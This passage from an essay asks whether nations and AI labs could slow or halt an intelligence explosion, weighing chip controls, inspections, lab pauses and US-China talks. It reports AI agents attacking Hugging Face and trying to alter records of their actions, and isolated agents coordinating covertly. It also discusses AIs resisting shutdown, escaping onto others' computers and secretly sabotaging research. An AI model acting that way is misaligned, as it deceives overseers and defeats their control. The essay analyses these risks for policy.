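In these cases, the whole world never gave up a large advantage for long. Nearly everyone held back when they gave up little by doing so, as with cloning, or when the pause was brief, as with recombinant DNA. The cases are therefore consistent with Vinge's claim about technologies that bring a decisive advantage, but they contradict the looser idea that people always build whatever they can. Four cases are too few to show how often restraint fails, and AI Impacts' collection can't show this either because AI Impacts looks for cases where restraint succeeded.

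Whether a restriction held depended less on how many people could break it than on whether they could benefit from breaking it in secret. Many clinics left human cloning alone, while a single government was enough to undermine the ban on biological weapons. A biologist who wants a Nobel prize has to make the work public, but an army can benefit from a weapon it keeps secret.

The size of an advantage is also partly a matter of opinion. Nixon gave up America's biological weapons because his government had concluded that they weren't worth having. Governments might conclude the same about superintelligence if they came to believe that nobody could control it.

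### How does frontier AI compare?

The advantage from AI is at least as large as the one from nuclear power, and AI also brings a military rivalry. Investors have a stake too, since optimism about AI had been the main cause of the past year's rise in share prices, according to Digital Journal's *Slow the AI race?* (2026). A columnist in Mint's *Data-centre slowdown* doubts that winning is worth so much. Because rivals copy one another's methods and hire one another's staff, the first company with a fully self-improving model might lead by only a month or two. Such a short lead weakens the case for racing, unless growth is so fast that a month is decisive.

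A ban on larger models would currently have to bind only perhaps a dozen companies, most of them in the United States and China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, as writing that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

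Advanced AI depends on a narrow supply of chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips. A Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's best AI chips, and three companies make nearly all the high-speed memory that goes with them. The United States has used this concentration to restrict China's supply since October 2022, but some chips still get through. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* recounts allegations made in November 2026 that smugglers had taken billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's chips into China.

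Large data centres are also hard to hide. A high-end AI chip of the early 2020s uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and networking, so 100,000 of them need as much electricity as a hundred thousand American homes. A secret site with a thousand chips could fit in an ordinary warehouse, but it would be slow. If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the two sites compare as follows:

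| Training run | 1,000 chips | 100,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (about 2 × 10²⁵ operations) | 19 months | 6 days |
| A hundred times larger | 158 years | 19 months |

A ban on the largest training runs would therefore be much easier to enforce than the ban on biological weapons, because an ordinary-looking medicine factory was enough to hide a biological weapons program.

This advantage will shrink as costs fall. Suppose the computing power needed to train a model to a given standard falls by two-thirds each year, and the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years. A model that costs a billion dollars to train today would then cost a million in just under five years. The same drop would take about nine years with the slowest estimate of software progress given earlier, and less than three with the fastest. A limit on the size of training runs would therefore have to keep falling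 or be combined with limits on research. A ban on research would be far harder to check, because some of it requires only a whiteboard.

Once developers release an open model, which anyone can download, nobody can recall it. China favours open models, and The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes President Xi Jinping's proposal that the BRICS countries form an open-source AI community. Open models don't make a ban on large training runs pointless, because people who download one still need the computers to train a better one. But if developers released a model that could do AI research well, governments would also have to watch the computers that ran it.

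### Could inspectors catch a cheat?

In 2023, the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check how companies use advanced chips to train AI models. Every owner of such chips would register them, and each chip would occasionally save a short digital fingerprint of the model it was working on. Companies would keep records of their training runs. Inspectors would pick chips at random, read the fingerprints and repeat small parts of the recorded training to check that the records matched the fingerprints.

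Inspectors wouldn't have to check many chips. If someone used 5 per cent of a country's registered chips for a forbidden training run, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of those chips 95 per cent of the time. But the sample can't include unregistered chips, so the method depends on counting chips as they leave the factory, and inspectors would need another way to find any that smugglers had already diverted. MIRI's proposed agreement relies on a similar combination of monitoring and limits on chips.

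Putting people inside the companies is simpler and could begin at once. In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR roughly the access that employees have. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators place in banks, and called this access the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable. By November, OpenAI had brought in what Mowshowitz called "somewhat embedded evaluators". Such evaluators could help two American companies trust each other, but China would have little reason to trust evaluators an American company had invited in. Neither the American nor the Chinese government has announced that it would let the other's inspectors into its data centres.

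### Letters and pauses

In March 2023, an open letter asked AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no leading company paused. Amodei thought a pause made little sense then because researchers could not learn much about dangerous models from ones that weak.

The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely, and strong public support. More than a hundred thousand people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump. The signatures show support far beyond one party or profession. But most of the signers gave up nothing by signing, and hardly any of them could have stopped a training run.

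Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other laboratories signed the letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They were closer to the work and asked for less, writing that society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with new risks (quoted in Reece, 2026). Because the signatories were building the machines, the letter is some evidence against Vinge's assumption that competitors always want to press on, although it requested only the option of delay.

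The first notable pauses followed an accident. In July 2026, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI said it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. Siegler (2026), in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?*, compared the mood to a yellow flag in motor racing, when drivers slow down and nobody may overtake, and noted that the companies had no formal agreement. Drivers obey a yellow flag because officials can see every car and punish anyone who overtakes, but nobody could monitor and punish the AI companies in this way.

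In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models after its agents probed government websites. Reuters then reported that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, over safety concerns. Less than two months later, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. These pauses show that a company will slow down somewhat when its own systems alarm it, but not what it would do if pausing meant losing its place to a competitor.

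In his September essay, Amodei wanted companies to take longer over safety rather than only react to accidents. He did not ask them to halt training. He argued that AI's growing role in its own development could outrun people's ability to control it, and that "an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

By his own figures, the United States couldn't gain that much time alone. If American companies stopped completely, a Chinese rival 6 to 12 months behind would catch up in 6 to 12 months. If American companies went at half speed, the rival would take twice as long to catch up, but the companies would still delay their own models by only 6 to 12 months. A longer delay requires China to slow down too, either by agreement or for lack of chips. Chinese companies might also slow down unintentionally if much of their progress comes from copying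 American models.

### Anthropic's six weeks

On 30 November, Amodei (2026) disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had put off training its next model. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company moved the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. It wanted to protect the model better against theft and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Smaller research projects continued. Anthropic moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, was moving over a hundred more, and said it would delay longer if it wasn't satisfied by January.

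*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic ever saw the original date or can check the new one. But Anthropic had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in its S-1 filing, where a false statement carries legal risk, so the post accepts that something was delayed. The delay doesn't seem to have hurt the company. Anthropic had released new models on 9 November, and its shares rose about 7 per cent on the day of the essay, though some of that rise probably came from index funds that had to buy them.

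So the delay is some evidence that a leading company can slow down without a rival's agreement, at least for six weeks and at little cost to its shareholders. It is much weaker evidence about a pause of several years. Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first. Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's strategy of leading the field in order to raise its standards also encourages others to race.

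Another of Anthropic's measures directly targets the feedback loop. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making its successors more capable. Amodei wants the law to make every leading company wait 60 to 90 days, with an exception for safety work, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

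This rule would set a minimum generation time, which is what prevents growth from becoming infinite in Ord's analysis. Even if training took no time at all, a company that waited 90 days between models could complete only four rounds a year. If each round doubled a model's capability, capability would increase 16-fold every year. With a 60-day wait it would increase 64-fold, and with a 14-day wait more than 60-million-fold. The rule would have little effect while training still takes months, but a large effect in a true explosion. The proposed wait applies only to a model that is much more capable than the last, so a company could avoid it by taking many small steps.

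OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, responded the same day by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could surpass people, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). To enforce such a limit, a regulator would need an agreed scale of intelligence, which researchers still lack. Amodei prefers thresholds that would block models that pass a certain level of capability without matching improvements in safety. These are more practical if they concern particular abilities, such as designing a virus.

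### Governments

Amodei concedes that voluntary measures aren't enough, because one company that ignored them could endanger everyone. But the American government has so far preferred them. President Trump said in September that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Three days later he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's name for AI in general). The signatories promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord isn't legally binding and doesn't limit how capable a model may be. Its auditors could still be useful later, since a government that wanted to enforce a limit would need people who already knew how the companies work.

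The United States and China have gone further than Vinge might have expected, though only as far as talks. In September they agreed to hold regular talks on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which match closely except that the American one uses "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese one uses "AI". Before the leaders met again in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries also planned to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to UA.News' *Treasury Secretary Bessent announces US-China dialogue on AI*.

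Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed people should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) adds that, according to the Chinese news agency, Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported a broader agreement on safety, but gave no verifiable terms. Keeping people in charge of weapons is a sensible aim, but it would not slow AI training.

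On the same day, Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "anything to control or stifle SI". HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit* notes that a new American rule further restricting China's access to advanced chips also appeared that day. The chip controls keep the supply narrow enough for a ban to be enforceable, but they also give China a reason to suspect that any American proposal for limits is meant to keep it behind.

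CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks slowing AI could be even harder than negotiating the nuclear treaties of the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed their first agreement to limit long-range missiles nine years later, when each could count the other's launchers by satellite. If an agreement to limit AI also took nine years, starting in 2026, it would come in 2035, about a year after the AI Futures Project's central estimate for the arrival of superintelligence.

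## Once it had begun, could it be stopped?

If no agreement came in time to prevent an intelligence explosion, people would have to stop one already under way. Chalmers noted that a defeater could arise before human-level AI, between human-level AI and AI+, or between AI+ and superintelligence, so an explosion might still be interrupted after it began. But by then machines would be doing the research, and there might be much less time.

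A halt would also have to last. The models that set off the intelligence explosion would still exist, so governments would have to keep anyone from running them again. They would again be trying to prevent an explosion, but anyone who broke the ban would have less research left to do than before.

An intelligence explosion might begin without anyone noticing. Its early stages would look much like a speed-up that will level off, so a government could still be debating prevention after it was too late. People who doubt anyone could stop an explosion expect it to move faster than humans can make decisions, expect more capable machines to resist, or think whoever is ahead would have too much to lose by stopping.

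### How fast would people have to react?

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge imagined a runaway "beyond any hope of control" and wondered what would happen a month or two after it started, or a day or two. Whether people could keep up depends on how long each generation of machines takes to produce the next. Suppose a government needs six months to reach a decision, and each generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last.

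| Generation time | Generations in six months | Intelligence after six months (start = 1) | Intelligence after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year | 0 or 1 | At most 1.1 | At most 1.1 |
| A month | 6 | 1.8 | At most 1.1 |
| A day | 182 | 34 million | 3.8 |

Growth would surely meet some limit before reaching 34 million, so that figure is not a forecast. But at one generation a day, a hundredfold gain would take seven weeks, and the government would decide more than four months too late. If each generation took a year instead, the government would have time to hold hearings before the gain reached that size.

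Training a leading model can currently take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). At that pace, the government would face two new generations during its six months. Developers could shorten the cycle by repeatedly improving a finished model instead of training a new one, or by making training more efficient, but Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how far either could go. Vinge's fear therefore fits the later stages of an explosion better than its start. A halt would be most likely to work early on, but that is also when it would be hardest to convince people that they needed one.

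Governments can sometimes act within hours. On 11 September 2001, American air-traffic controllers cleared about 4,500 aircraft from the sky in roughly two and a half hours. They could do this because they already knew where the planes were, could talk to the pilots and had the authority to order them to land. No government is known to have a comparable system for data centres.

### Would the machines resist?

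Even a prompt decision to stop the machine would fail if nobody could carry it out. Good thought control depended on the machine being docile, and Vinge doubted that people could confine a mind that thinks far faster than they do. The general argument is that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to keep people from switching it off, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

Chan and colleagues suggest that as people do less of the research, they could lose the expertise to recognise that something has gone wrong, and then nobody would order a halt. A system with harmful goals might also tamper with the training of its successors. Chan and colleagues point out that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the agents tried to alter the records of what they had done. Investigators still reconstructed the attack, but that might be harder with more capable agents.

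### Would the leader want to stop?

Fast growth makes a lead more valuable, and the leader would lose it by stopping for long. Its rivals would gain the most from a halt, but they couldn't order one inside its laboratories. Chan and colleagues warn that a state might turn a modest military lead into a decisive one, and that rivals who saw this coming might attack first or threaten to.

But a lead also lets a developer halt briefly. A developer that is six months ahead can stop for three months and still be three months ahead, however fast the growth, as long as its rivals don't use the time to copy its methods. A leader that expects to lose control of its machines has nothing to gain by continuing. So the leader is most likely to stop if it fears losing control and is well ahead, and least likely to stop in a close race like the current one among American companies.

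### Data centres, power and chips

An intelligence explosion would run on equipment that people own, supply and maintain. A data centre's operators could disconnect it within minutes. If the explosion came from software alone, it would have to use existing chips, and a government that had kept a register of those chips would know where they were.

Switching off most of the machines might not be enough. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about ten trillion tokens (words or parts of words) a day. They assume that a model needs about 500,000 tokens to do a day of a researcher's work. Once models are as good as the best researchers, and if they need no more computing power to run than today's, OpenAI could therefore run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. The true figure could be ten times higher or lower. If the authorities shut down nine-tenths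 of the computers, the rest could still support two million. But these would have far less computing power for experiments, which might slow their research more than the drop in their numbers.

Chan and colleagues also think that more capable systems might escape and form lasting networks on other people's computers, which nobody could remove by disconnecting one data centre. But an escaped system might be unable to continue the explosion. Developers train the largest models on thousands of chips with very fast connections, and scattered hijacked computers would be a poor substitute. People might therefore stop an explosion without finding every copy, unless the systems had learned to improve themselves with little computing power.

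The operators would also have to be willing to shut the machines down. By then hospitals, banks and power companies might depend on the same data centres, so a shutdown could do immediate harm, and some people would still dispute the danger it was meant to prevent. If only one country shut down its machines, the intelligence explosion could continue in another.

### Could other machines block it?

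Good (1962) thought there should eventually be only one of these machines, under United Nations control, because several might come into conflict. Chalmers's analysis gives a reason to want several, since existing AI+ systems might be able to block a newcomer determined to create successors. If the first system were determined to do so, no other machine could stop it.

This protection requires machines whose goals aren't all the same. A company can run millions of copies of one model, but if the model values successors, every copy will too. Before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI had set about 1,200 agents to work in isolation from one another, but Chan and colleagues recount that the agents coordinated through a makeshift message board. Models from different companies might check one another better, although a much more capable new model could overpower or deceive them all.

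Chalmers also suggested that designers give the first AI and AI+ systems a strong aversion to creating further systems, study them, and go on to the next generation only if they were satisfied. He called the result a "cautious intelligence explosion" and considered it "very far from foolproof". Companies now want AI to do AI research, which is the opposite of what he proposed. A sufficiently intelligent system might also reject the values its designers gave it. Chalmers thought this possible if, as Immanuel Kant held, some values are more rational than others.

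### Would a machine want a successor?

Perhaps no one would have to build in the reluctance. The usual view is that AI systems that can improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost any goal. *Won’t AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, puts it this way. The law professor Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, argues that such a system would have good reason not to. If people should fear a more capable machine whose goals differ from theirs, then so should a machine that is thinking of building one. (Salib treats talk of a machine's fears as a metaphor for how it would act.)

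Suppose that engineers reward an AI for making paper clips, and it learns to care about bending metal into the right shape. It then trains a more capable successor with the same rewards. The successor discovers that casting paper clips is more efficient and learns to care about casting. The successor makes more paper clips, but it competes for metal with the first AI and may try to get rid of it. The first AI could copy the rewards exactly, but not the goals it had learned from them, because those goals are spread across billions of numbers that neither people nor machines can yet interpret.

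AI systems can learn goals their designers didn't intend. Salib cites an AI that researchers rewarded for opening chests, each of which required one key. In training there were always more chests than keys, so the AI learned to collect every key. When the researchers later provided twice as many keys as chests, it still collected them all before opening the last chest.

Salib concludes that the outcome depends on the order in which AI acquires three abilities: recognising the danger of a more capable system, building one, and ensuring that it shares its creator's goals. He expects them to arrive in that order, because most people can understand the danger, only a few can advance the state of the art in AI, and nobody has yet solved the problem of giving a highly capable system the right goals. He therefore predicts that progress will stall for a time at roughly human level, at least if the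 machines can influence it. That would give people a chance to solve the problem of goals before the machines did.

The main weakness of this argument is that the machines may not get to choose whether to build their successors. Developers can tell a model to work on its successor and train it until it does. Salib accepts that people might push AI past human level themselves, or do the research with narrow systems that have no awareness of goals. At Anthropic, AI already seems to have sped up research mainly by assisting people, which doesn't require it to want a successor.

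Some improvements also carry less risk for the machine. Good's selfish machine might still agree to become larger. Salib replies that people would probably notice if a machine started building a chip factory to make itself faster, and that a copy could become a rival if each machine cared only about the paper clips it made itself. But a machine could rent computers instead of building a factory, and copies that cared about the total number of paper clips would have no reason to compete. A large number of fast copies might be enough to speed up research enormously.

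A machine might also decide that building a more powerful successor was worth the risk. Chalmers imagined a crisis in which the world could be saved only by building one immediately, with no time to get the successor's values right. Salib points out that developers tend to stop running old models when they have better ones. He takes this as another reason for machines to oppose progress, but a machine that expected its makers to replace it anyway might prefer to build the replacement itself.

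Salib thinks machines might avoid a race more easily than people can, because they could show one another their code and there would be few of them at first. He suggests that they might secretly sabotage human research to keep anyone from building a superintelligence. That would stop an intelligence explosion, but only because people had already lost control of their laboratories. His argument shows that a machine able to improve itself would not necessarily want to, but it doesn't give people a reliable way to stop one that does.

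### Preparing before it begins

Chan and colleagues published their paper on 28 September 2026. It has more than 20 authors, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark. Stan (2026) notes in *The window for action may close* that they wrote in a personal capacity.

They write that automating AI research "might soon" trigger an explosion, but they don't give a probability. They describe the evidence as preliminary and sometimes mixed, and say that AI's gains in research productivity have not yet reached the necessary threshold but are probably approaching it. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, reported them as saying that self-improving models "will create" an explosion, a stronger claim than any in the paper.

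Their calculation begins at the point when AI does all the research. They use estimates by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill that put r, the returns to research effort, between 1.2 and 1.9 in three areas of AI. The margin of error includes values below 1 in two of the three. If r stayed near the average and nothing else held research back, each doubling of software quality would take 76 per cent as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months. In the time a government took to make a six-month decision, software would then advance as much as it would in five years at today's pace.

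The 17-month figure depends on an unusual assumption. In the estimates that Chan and colleagues use, twice as many researchers achieve about 2.6 times as much, but in the standard model they achieve at most twice as much. If they achieved only 1.5 times as much and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about three years. That would give governments more time, but still less than many treaties take.

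Chan and colleagues conclude: "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close." Besides the speed, they fear that people would lose oversight of the research and that whoever controlled the best systems could become too powerful for courts, legislatures or other states to restrain. They want governments to do three things in advance:

- **Find out what is happening inside the companies.** Developers would report how much of their research AI does, how fast it is progressing and how they divide spending between staff, experiments and running AI. Outsiders might also test new systems before the companies use them internally.
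- **Prepare ways to steer and slow an explosion.** Governments could limit how much capabilities may rise in a given period, develop tools to verify international agreements, and arrange with data centres to pause particular AI research work.
- **Prepare to adapt.** This includes emergency plans, faster decisions with the help of AI, and better defences against biological attacks.

They don't call for a permanent ban, and they warn that a government could abuse such powers by slowing every company except one it favours. The plan to pause particular work is the closest to what the air-traffic controllers had in 2001. It could shorten a six-month decision to hours if governments had already decided who could give the order and data-centre operators knew which machines to stop.

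Governments would also have to decide when to use it. On Chan and colleagues' figures, progress would reach twice its old pace after nine and a half months and ten times its old pace after 17. A government that took six months to decide, starting when the pace had doubled, would finish less than two months before progress became ten times as fast. If it waited until progress was five times as fast, it would have less than two months to decide and act before that point. But acting early risks a false alarm, since a speed-up like Anthropic's may still level off.
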